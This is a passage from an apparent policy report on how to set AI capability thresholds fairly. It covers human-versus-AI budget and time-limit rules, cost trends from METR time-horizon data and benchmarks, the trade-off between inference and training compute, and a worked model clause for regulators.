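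But a slow system is easier to control, because people have time to notice what it is doing and stop it. Experts might also do better with three weeks instead of an afternoon, as they did with the longer limits on RE-Bench. Testing a slow system also takes longer, because testers can do many three-week runs at once but still have to wait three weeks for the results.

On balance, a slow win by the AI should count if the work has no deadline and the people had the same amount of time. If the work has a deadline, a late answer is a failure, however good it is.

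### A rule of thumb

For work with a real deadline, that deadline should be the wall-clock limit for both sides. The clock should start when the information arrives and include any checking the job requires. Within that limit, each side may use as many people or AI copies as the budget rule allows. If a hospital needs a scan read within 30 minutes and a doctor must spend 20 minutes checking the answer, the answer must be ready in 10. An answer that is ready in one minute earns no extra credit unless the patient benefits.

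Work without a deadline still needs a limit, or the test might never end. A sensible starting point is the calendar time that people normally take, extended to allow for how much faster AI may become before the next test. With m months until that test and speed doubling every three months, the limit is:

normal calendar time × 2^(m/3)

If the next test is in six months, the limit is four times the normal time. A task that usually takes a week gets four weeks, and the experts can spread their paid hours over the same four weeks. A system that needs all four weeks to win today would probably need only one by the next test. If the next test were a year away, the limit for that task would be 16 weeks, which is a good reason to test more often. The doubling time comes mostly from digital tasks, so work that depends on physical experiments should get a smaller extension.

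Human participants and AI agents both need to know the time limit before they start. METR recommends this because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day, and an agent may too. Testers should set limits task by task, since one domain can include both quick and slow work. A doctor has minutes to treat a patient who has stopped breathing but may spend months working out why a rare disease runs in a family.

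## Checking whether longer tasks are being bought at rising cost

AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago, measured by how long the tasks take people. Developers may have achieved this partly by spending more on each task. If that spending is rising faster than what people would be paid to do the same work, AI may pass a threshold with a high spending cap long before it passes one with an equal-cost rule. If it isn't, the two rules will give the same result more often. Ord and one of his critics reached opposite conclusions about this from METR's data.

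### What a time horizon measures

To find an agent's time horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks and 20% of the time on 8-hour tasks.

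The time a human takes measures how hard a task is, but not how much the agent spends on it. METR sets a token limit and a time limit for each run, then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. It told Ord that it lets agents work until their performance levels off, without worrying much about overspending. Two models could therefore have the same 2-hour horizon even if one costs $2 a task and the other $200. A time horizon comes from a test with a budget cap that METR considers high enough, whereas the expenditure horizon is itself a sum of money.

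According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because its older one couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

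ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times in different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's cost per human hour could therefore fall as its horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes, then rise again.

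AI becomes less cost-competitive on longer tasks only if its bill grows faster than task length, since human labor also costs more on longer tasks. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $120 for a 1-hour task and $3,240 for a 27-hour one. If an AI system's bill rose from $4 to $108 over the same range, it would still cost about 3% as much as the engineer.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

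Ord tests this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* by dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. A model that needs $10 for a 2-hour task costs $5 an hour. He had reason to expect this hourly cost to rise, because over seven years models had grown about 4,000-fold and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains had offset part of this growth.

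Ord could not use METR's total spending, because METR often spends far more than a model needs. He instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reaches as its budget per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line. For each model, he found the diagonal with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He considers this point closer to what METR's headline figures measure.

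| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

The range from $0.40 to $350 mixes two measures, since the low figure is for a model at its most efficient point, or "sweet spot", and the high figure is for a model at its limit. The sweet spots alone range from $0.40 to $40.

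Costs rise steeply as a model nears its limit. With GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a 2-hour task costs about $240, so a task less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much. With o3, a 1.5-hour task costs $525 and the model fails it half the time, while a human engineer would charge $180.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending. If so, AI would reach each new task length at an impractical price, and everyday use would fall further behind METR's trend.

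He also lists several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some models gave no answer until the last moment, which hid their earlier progress and distorted their curves. The prices for OpenAI's models were apparently estimates based on the older o1, so their true costs may be several times lower. This matters because o3 and GPT-5 look the most expensive. If o3's true cost were a fifth of the estimate, the model would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon, less than the engineer.

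### The case that costs have kept pace with wages

A critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's prices, then divided it by the human cost of the same task. The main result covers only tasks that a model solved and that took people between about 0.8 and 1.3 times that model's time horizon. Frontier models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that percentage had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

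The critic then checked whether models were extending their horizons through a few very expensive successes. Among solved tasks, the longer ones cost less relative to human pay, though this is probably because models solve only the long tasks that happen to be cheap for them.

In the last test, the critic estimated how fast time horizons would have grown if spending had been capped at a fraction of the human cost. For each task length, the critic estimated the chance that a model solves the task and the chance that a solution costs less than the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which the product of these two chances is at least 50%. Suppose a model solves 70% of 1-hour tasks, with 80% of the solutions under the cap, and 55% of 2-hour tasks, with 85% under the cap. The products are 56% and 47%, so the affordable horizon is between 1 and 2 hours. The ordinary horizon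 is above 2 hours, because the model solves more than half of the 2-hour tasks when cost is ignored.

The horizon's doubling time was between 3.0 and 3.3 months, both with no spending cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost. If the doubling time stays the same, a tight budget delays each milestone by a fixed period. For example, a cap that halves the horizon delays each milestone by one doubling, or about three months.

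One weakness of this analysis is that the 3% figure leaves out failed runs. Including them clearly raised the cost of o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but made little difference for most other models. The critic also had to estimate costs by averaging each model's input and output prices, because METR's data gave only total tokens per run, and checked the estimates against a few runs with known costs. Finally, METR used different harnesses for different models, which makes their costs harder to compare.

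### Why the two answers differ

The critic's main objection is that Ord divides the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. METR's chart applies the same cap to every task and counts unfinished runs as failures. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it. The cap must be high enough to cover those tasks, but Ord divides it by the horizon, which is shorter.

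Suppose a model with a $2 cap has a 1-hour horizon. Raising the cap to $20 lets it also solve some 6-hour tasks at $20 each, which lifts its horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method puts the model's cost at $20 / 1.6, or $12.50 an hour. But if the model still spends only $2 on a 1.6-hour task, that figure is too high for both kinds of task, because the 1.6-hour task costs $1.25 an hour and the 6-hour tasks cost $3.33 an hour.

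In METR's data, GPT-5 solved one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a spending cap of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The critic estimates that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could easily hide the true trend or create a false one.

| | Ord | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Data | METR's chart of horizon against budget | Token counts from individual runs |
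| Cost counted | The cap needed to reach the horizon | The cost of successful runs near the horizon |
| Compared with | Length of the horizon | Human cost of the same tasks |
| Prices of OpenAI's models | Apparently estimated from o1 | Mostly each model's own listed prices |
| Question answered | How high must the cap be? | What does a success usually cost? |

The critic has the stronger case on the trend. The cost of actual runs is better evidence of what AI work costs than a cap most runs never reach. The critic's data also cover more models, including newer ones. Longer tasks cost more in total, but there is no good evidence that they cost more relative to human pay.

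Ord's curves are still useful for setting a spending cap, because they show how much spending a model needs to reach its full horizon. The 3% figure is a median, so a cap at that level would cut off about half of the successful runs near the horizon.

Even under much less favourable assumptions, AI stays cheaper than people on these tasks. Doubling the 3% to allow for failed runs gives 6% of the human cost, or 30% if the human times are also five times too long. An equal-cost rule would therefore rarely stop a system from beating people on this kind of software task, which fits Cunningham's claim that machines either do a task cheaply or can't do it at all.

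If a system costs 3% as much as a person, it could make 33 attempts for the same money, so a test that gave both the same budget might produce a longer time horizon than METR reports. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Retries would help most with the remaining third, which it solved only some of the time, provided there was a way to identify the right answer.

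Models might also be able to solve some of the tasks that seem impossible for them. METR runs each task six times, and a model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all six runs 74% of the time. With 33 independent attempts, it would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

METR's 27-hour results need the same analysis. At $120 an hour, an equal-cost rule would allow $3,240 for a 27-hour task, and 3% of that is about $97.

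### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

A recent physics benchmark, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), shows that AI can be cheap on demanding work. It tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, each with an answer that a computer could check. A world expert would typically need about a day or less per problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

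Many of the problems adapt an earlier calculation. In one, the solver has to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five dimensions. This means finding the original paper, changing the equations and writing a program to solve them, taking care at points where the equations break down. Someone who helped write the original paper took about a day, and other experts would probably have needed several.

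The agents could search the web and run programs. They had no limit on money or tokens, but most tasks had an eight-hour time limit.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Total cost | Tokens used | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | 37 million | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | 211 million | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | 607 million | $2.79 |
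| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | 1,026 million | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3, at list prices | 21 | $312 | 972 million | $14.84 |

Astra cost $2.33 per problem attempted. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour day, about 340 times as much. Even if the expert needed only two hours for a problem, they would cost about 86 times as much as Astra.

A physicist using Astra for real research has no answer key and might want to check the result. Under the GDPval formula, checking could cost up to about $782 per problem before the physicist would do better working alone. That would pay for almost eight hours, nearly as long as the calculation itself.

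The human data in this comparison are weaker than the machine data. Chandra and colleagues estimated expert time instead of timing people on all 50 problems, and they didn't measure how often experts get such problems right. But experts clearly make mistakes. The researchers at first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

The results also show why capping tokens can be a misleading way to control spending. DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much. Astra averaged 0.75 million tokens per problem and DeepSeek averaged 20.5 million, so a cap of 5 million per problem would make DeepSeek fail even though it costs less.

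Spread over an eight-hour day, Astra cost about 29 cents an hour, less than any model at its sweet spot on Ord's chart. Prices and models have changed since that chart, but task difficulty also matters. Ord's highest costs are for tasks that models fail half the time, while Astra solved all but one of the 50 physics problems. Testers looking for rising costs need tasks near the system's limit.

### What follows for thresholds

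For software tasks and well-defined calculations, the choice of budget rule will often make no difference, because AI costs so much less than people. The rules are more likely to give different results on tasks at the edge of a new model's ability, though the difference may not last long. If a system's affordable horizon is half of what a threshold requires and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold before the next test by a regulator who tests twice a year.

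But these tasks are unusually well suited to AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so developers can train models on huge numbers of automatically marked attempts. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also found that agents do much worse when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

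METR's latest tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate and found that those implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability instead of METR's own measurements. But if horizons on everyday work are this much shorter, the 3% cost figure may not apply to that work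 either.

Even within physics, researchers have to do more than calculate. They also choose a question, turn it into something they can calculate and look for an easier version if they get stuck. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at changing direction when stuck and tend to propose problems that people find uninteresting. The researchers couldn't quantify this and accept that others may have had different experiences.

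If a generality threshold used these 50 problems to represent theoretical physics, AI would count as beating humans across the whole field for less than $3 a problem, even though people still had to choose the problems. A drafter should therefore either call the domain "well-defined calculations in theoretical physics" or add tasks that cover the rest of the job. Those tasks will probably need human graders, whose pay could easily exceed the cost of the AI.

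## Keeping a threshold valid when spending alone can cross it

A system can fail a threshold test in January and pass it in July with the same weights. Someone may spend more on each task, build a better harness, or wait until prices fall enough for a passing run to fit the budget. None of these requires more training, so a halt on training doesn't prevent them.

### Three ways to cross the line

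The hypothetical system from earlier scores 80% at $100 a task, passes the expert's 85% at about $510 and reaches 92% at $5,000. The budget rule determines whether a later change turns its loss to the expert into a win.

More spending can't change an equal-cost verdict, because that rule fixes the budget at $100. Under a capped-budget rule, it can change the verdict if the testers stopped below the cap to save money. It also matters outside the test whenever somebody can afford more than the cap. The effect can be large. In his 2025 report for GovAI, Ord writes that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when the finished model played without looking ahead and 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. The best human players are in the low 3,000s, so the same weights were level with a top professional or far above all of them, depending on how much computation went into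 each move.

A better harness can change the verdict under any rule, as it did when two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC Prize games. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that tools, prompting, harnesses and similar techniques triple efficiency each year. At that rate, after two years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^24. A frozen model would gain less, because some of these techniques involve further training.

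Falling prices affect any rule that states its budget in dollars. If inference prices fell by a factor of 5.1, the $510 run would cost $100 and the invented system would match the expert at equal cost. A cap in tokens would avoid this, but it would no longer reflect what an employer or attacker can afford.

### How much extra inference can replace training

Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Using AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, Jones found that a system trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same performance with about 15 times less inference compute, down to a minimum.

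*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate for language models, based on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The token counts differ by a factor of about 14, close to Jones's result for Hex, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The difference in computation is probably smaller than 14, because models with less training are usually smaller and need less computation per token.

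Other estimates are similar. Ord's rule of thumb implies a factor of about 27, and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson gave a range of 10 to 100. The table applies each rate to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference.

| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces ten times the training | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10 times | 10^28 FLOP |
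| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Jones, for Hex | 15 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100 times | 10^26 FLOP |

Even at the least favourable exchange rate, a model given 10,000 times the inference performs like one trained with a hundred times as much compute, so the rate does little to protect a training threshold. Plateaus protect it more, because they can stop a model from benefiting from that much inference.

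Ruiloba Portilla found that gains shrank and eventually stopped in every release period, and that models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens. This weakens Ord's worry but doesn't remove it. The analysis covers single runs, not repeated attempts with a way of choosing among them, and the number of tokens models can use productively has generally grown.

The trade-off also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, which was trained with a ninth of the compute. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar pattern from a simplified mathematical model, in which extra attempts help more than extra training when the task is easy enough and the program that scores the attempts is good.

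### Inference after training and inside it

Ord's report for GovAI distinguishes inference at deployment, which makes a finished model perform better on the task at hand, from inference during training, which produces material for training the next model. The two kinds of inference weaken training-compute rules for different reasons.

Using more inference compute at deployment raises a model's ability without changing its training compute. Ord suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, may outperform a system trained with 10^26 FLOP even though it was trained with less. Inference will also be harder for inspectors to monitor, because a developer can spread it over many smaller data centres, while a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place.

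Computation used for inference during training can still count towards the threshold, and Ord says it does under the EU AI Act. But the Act requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. A company could use expensive runs to train a much better model, keep it for internal use and leave regulators unaware of how capable it was. Regulators might not even be able to tell whether progress was accelerating.

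When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had visibly made the full AlphaGo Zero cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of it in 2026 either, but found conditions that would make it easier. Models have been halving in size about every 15 months relative to what a standard formula recommends for their training compute, so generating training data with them takes less compute.

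A drafter can close one gap by defining training compute to include the compute used to produce training data. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP generating and checking solutions, then trains a new model on the best ones with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model is legal under a limit of 10^24 FLOP that counts only the final run. If the limit also counts the compute that produced the data, the developer has used about eleven times the limit.

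### What existing and proposed thresholds count

The main legal thresholds all use training compute, and so does the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence | Does the figure include running the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | No |
| US executive order, since rescinded | 10^26 | Reports to the government | No |
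| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus a revenue test | Transparency duties | No |
| Draft treaty | 10^22 | Declaration, approval and oversight of training | No |
| Draft treaty | 10^23 for post-training, the refinement of an existing model | Ban | No |
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban on training | No |

The EU's Code of Practice, which details what the Act requires of the most advanced models, does tell developers to account for inference compute. The EU's AI Office can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. According to Ord, the EU could therefore move towards thresholds based on tests with large inference budgets without changing the Act, while California could not do so under SB 53.

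### How long an expensive win stays expensive

If AI beats people at R times the human price and the cost of that performance falls by a factor of f each year, it reaches equal cost after this many years:

t = log(R) / log(f)

If prices fall tenfold a year, an AI that beats humans at 100 times the human price will match that price in two years. For a task an expert charges $100 to do, the AI's cost falls from $10,000 to $1,000 after one year and $100 after two.

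Recent measurements are close to that rate on average. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. It priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens, so its figures account for newer models that cost less per token but use more tokens.

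How fast prices fall depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The table shows how long different wins would take to reach equal cost.

| Measurement | Fall per year | From 100 times the human price | From 5.1 times, as for the invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
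| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA scores | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models, low estimate | 5-fold | 2.9 years | 12 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models, high estimate | 10-fold | 2 years | 8.5 months |
| Roodman, average of five benchmarks | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 7.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA scores | 31-fold | 1.3 years | 5.7 months |

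Costs can fall even faster in individual cases. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents, a more than 700-fold drop.

Expensive wins are usually at the top of what AI can do, where prices have fallen fastest, so a drafter should be wary of assuming a slow decline. But the evidence comes mostly from tests with short, checkable answers. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on software engineering to tell whether prices there had fallen at all. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell roughly threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. It also says the decline may slow, since very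 small models may never work well as agents. Models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly real work gets cheaper.

### Whether prices would keep falling during a halt

These price falls came mostly from new, more capable models rather than discounts on old ones, so they happened in steps as companies released those models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) followed the same models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their posted prices per token fell by only about 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, but buyers got more capability for their money.

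A halt on all training would therefore remove the main reason that prices fall, though better chips would still lower them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain from hardware at about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the invented system would take 6.2 years to match the expert at equal cost, instead of 7.6 months, and a system that wins at 100 times the human price would take almost 18 years to reach equal cost. The actual times would probably be shorter, because engineers can make an existing model run more efficiently, and companies with nothing new to sell might cut their prices.

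Most proposals would ban only large training runs, though. A developer could still train a small model to imitate a large one's answers (distillation) and sell it at a fraction of the large model's price. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow many such models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed workload fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

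If a drafter relies on a halt to keep an expensive system expensive, the halt also has to cover small models trained on that system's output. Otherwise, the drafter has to protect the threshold against ordinary price falls.

### Testing at a higher budget than the rule allows

Testers can protect an equal-cost threshold by giving the machine the budget that would be equivalent to the human's cost at the time of the next test. With m months until that test and prices falling by a factor of f a year, the budget is:

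human cost × f^(m/12)

For an expert who costs $100 a task, this gives:

| Time until the next test | Prices fall 5-fold a year | 13-fold | 31-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $150 | $190 | $236 |
| 6 months | $224 | $361 | $557 |
| 12 months | $500 | $1,300 | $3,100 |
| 24 months | $2,500 | $16,900 | $96,100 |

The hypothetical system beats the expert when it can spend more than about $510. At the average rate of price decline, a test repeated every six months would have a $361 budget, so the system would fail and have to be tested again six months later. If the next test were a year away, the budget would be $1,300, and the system would pass and trigger the halt immediately.

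The main objection is false alarms, in which the halt comes before the system can match the expert at equal cost. The halt would come 7.6 months too early if the system's price fell 13-fold a year, and three years too early if it fell only 1.7-fold a year. More frequent tests reduce this error because they need a smaller allowance for future prices.

A high budget also makes testing expensive. Suppose a threshold covers 50 domains with 100 tasks each, and testers run every task five times. Those 25,000 runs could cost up to $125 million with a cap of $5,000 per run, or about $9 million with a cap of $361. Actual bills are often far below the cap. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents working on long AI research tasks cost between $3.90 and $89.90 per task on average, depending on the model. At those prices, 25,000 runs would cost between about $98,000 and $2.2 million. Testers can save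 more by starting every run with a small allowance and raising it only for runs that haven't finished.

### Leaving a margin below the line

Testers can instead keep the human's budget and trigger the rule when the machine comes close to the human score. If extra spending adds s points per tenfold increase, prices fall by a factor of f a year and the next test is y years away, the margin should be:

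s × log10(f) × y

The hypothetical system gains about 7 points for each tenfold increase in spending. Prices fall 13-fold a year and the next test is six months away, so the margin is about 4 points. The rule would apply at 81% instead of 85%, and the system, which scores 80% at $100, would stay just below that threshold.

This gives the same verdict as the test with a $361 budget, because both methods estimate what the system could do after six months of falling prices. A margin costs less, but testers must know how steeply the score rises with spending in each domain. Based on the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured, FrontierMath would need a margin of about 6.5 points and HealthBench less than a tenth of a point. Using one margin for all domains would cause false alarms in medicine or miss crossings in mathematics.

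A new harness is a bigger problem. The two changed settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC Prize's public games by 25 points. A margin that large would halt training while systems still lose badly to people. Margins therefore suit gradual changes such as falling prices, and testers need another defence against sudden jumps.

### Retesting on a schedule and after changes

Regular tests limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. But prices fall in steps and a new harness can appear on any day, so a fixed schedule isn't enough. A rule should also require a new test when a developer releases a much cheaper version of a system, or a harness that clearly improves the system's results.

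The usual objection is the cost of testing. Although reaching a given score gets cheaper every year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark has stayed flat or risen, because evaluators keep testing larger models that reason for longer. Running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, costs thousands of dollars for some models. A regulator who always tests the newest systems shouldn't expect testing to get cheaper.

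But retests don't have to cover every domain. If a system has already won 30 of 50 domains and lost 12 by a wide margin, testers can concentrate on the remaining eight. At 100 tasks per domain and five runs each, that takes 4,000 runs instead of 25,000. They should still run a few tasks from the 12 clear losses, in case a new harness has helped there.

Learning that a harness exists is harder. Customers build their own and have no reason to report them, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do the same. Regulators could run a small, secret set of tasks every month with the best harnesses they can find, then order a full test if the score jumps. They would still miss harnesses that companies and attackers keep private.

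A retest also detects a crossing only after it has happened. If a two-year-old model passes because of a new harness, halting training will stop its successors but won't restrict the model itself. The rule therefore has to specify what happens to a finished system that crosses the threshold, such as stronger protection of its weights or limits on who may run it and at what scale.

### Limiting inference itself

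Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping the rate of computation while an AI system is running, in addition to capping computation in training. A rate cap can limit how many copies a developer runs and how fast they work together, but it does much less to limit the budget per task.

Suppose the cap is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can deliver. At $2 per chip-hour, a $5,000 run uses 2,500 chip-hours, which those chips could supply in 90 seconds. If the developer had to spread the run over a day, it would need only about 104 chips. A cap low enough to prevent that run would also restrict many ordinary businesses, most of them using AI for something harmless.

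A cap in FLOP also becomes looser over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computation therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict.

Regulating how a model is used is harder than regulating the model itself, so Ord considers a compromise that keeps the 10^26 threshold for training and adds a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models given extra training to make good use of large inference budgets. This would cover more of the models that heavy spending can improve, without requiring regulators to monitor every customer. But regulators would have to decide which models have had that training, and most leading models now reason at length before answering.

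Limits on inference make the most sense after a system has crossed the threshold, and for the few organizations that could run it at huge scale. A laboratory with a million chips could do far more with an AI that does research than a company with a hundred, and inspectors can count chips at a few large sites more easily than they can monitor every task. For smaller users, and for systems that haven't yet crossed the threshold, frequent tests at a budget adjusted for falling prices are a better safeguard, because they burden developers and testers rather than most customers.

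## Writing the test into a threshold: a worked example

A drafter has to combine all these choices in one legal text. The model clause below leaves two figures open, the budget per task (B) and the time limit (T).

1. An AI system crosses the threshold when it outperforms the human baseline in more than five of the ten domains in the schedule.
2. The human baseline is the average score of qualified experts who each receive $400 and one working day per task, including those who fail. To outperform it, the system must lead by more than the statistical margin in the schedule.
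3. The system may spend up to B dollars on each task. Testers count failed runs, tools and human help, and may not move unspent money to another task.
4. The system must give one final answer within T hours of receiving the task, without access to the answer key.
5. The regulator sets B and T before the test and appoints the testers, who use the harness that scores highest on separate practice tasks.
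6. Testers publish the scores at B and at lower and higher budgets, with the prices, the harness and the reason each run ended.
7. The regulator repeats the test every six months, and sooner after a large price cut or a clearly better harness.

### Ten domains and several verdicts

Suppose testers apply the clause to one system, raising its budget in steps up to $400,000 a task. For each domain, the table gives the lowest cost at which the system beats the experts. All the figures are invented.

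| Domain | Lowest winning cost per task | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $3 | 10 minutes |
| Mathematics | $20 | 1 hour |
| Software | $90 | 5 hours |
| Data analysis | $350 | 7 hours |
| AI research | $1,900 | 60 hours |
| Cybersecurity | $3,600 | 40 hours |
| Law | $30,000 | 20 hours |
| Engineering design | $90,000 | 22 hours |
| Medicine | $320,000 | 15 hours |
| Negotiation | No win up to $400,000 | – |

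The system wins four domains at $400, six at $4,000 and nine at $400,000. The next table shows the verdict under each rule with no time limit, with a 24-hour limit, and with no time limit after prices fall tenfold.

| Rule | Wins today | Wins within 24 hours | Wins after the price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost, $400 | 4, not crossed | 4, not crossed | 6, crossed |
| Cap of $2,000 | 5, not crossed | 4, not crossed | 6, crossed |
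| Cap of $4,000 | 6, crossed | 4, not crossed | 7, crossed |
| Cap of $400,000 | 9, crossed | 7, crossed | At least 9, crossed |
| No limit | At least 9, crossed | At least 7, crossed | At least 9, crossed |

The 24-hour limit removes the wins in AI research and cybersecurity. In both, each step depends on the result of the one before, so running more copies wouldn't finish the work sooner. The price fall brings those two wins within $400. If both applied, the system would still win only four domains at $400, because cheaper tokens don't make it faster.

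AI research rarely has a deadline the next morning, and an attacker can usually wait a weekend, so a 24-hour limit is too short for both, even though the experts get one working day. With six months until the next test, the rule of thumb for work without a deadline allows four times the normal calendar time, or 96 hours, which is enough for the AI's wins in both domains to count. A drafter who based the limit on the experts' working day would accidentally exclude the two most dangerous domains on the list.

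The system also crosses the threshold under the mixed rule suggested earlier, which sets a cost cap for dangerous domains and requires equal cost in the rest. It wins in four domains at $400, and in AI research and cybersecurity under a $4,000 cap.

### The cap and who sets it

With no time limit, the system stays below the threshold when its spending is capped at five times the human cost but crosses it when the cap is ten times. The regulator therefore has to set the cap before the test and state which spender the cap represents.

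A threshold can include both a score and a cost. *ARC Prize 2025* offered its grand prize for a score of at least 85% at roughly $2.50 a task, and contestants knew both figures before they started.

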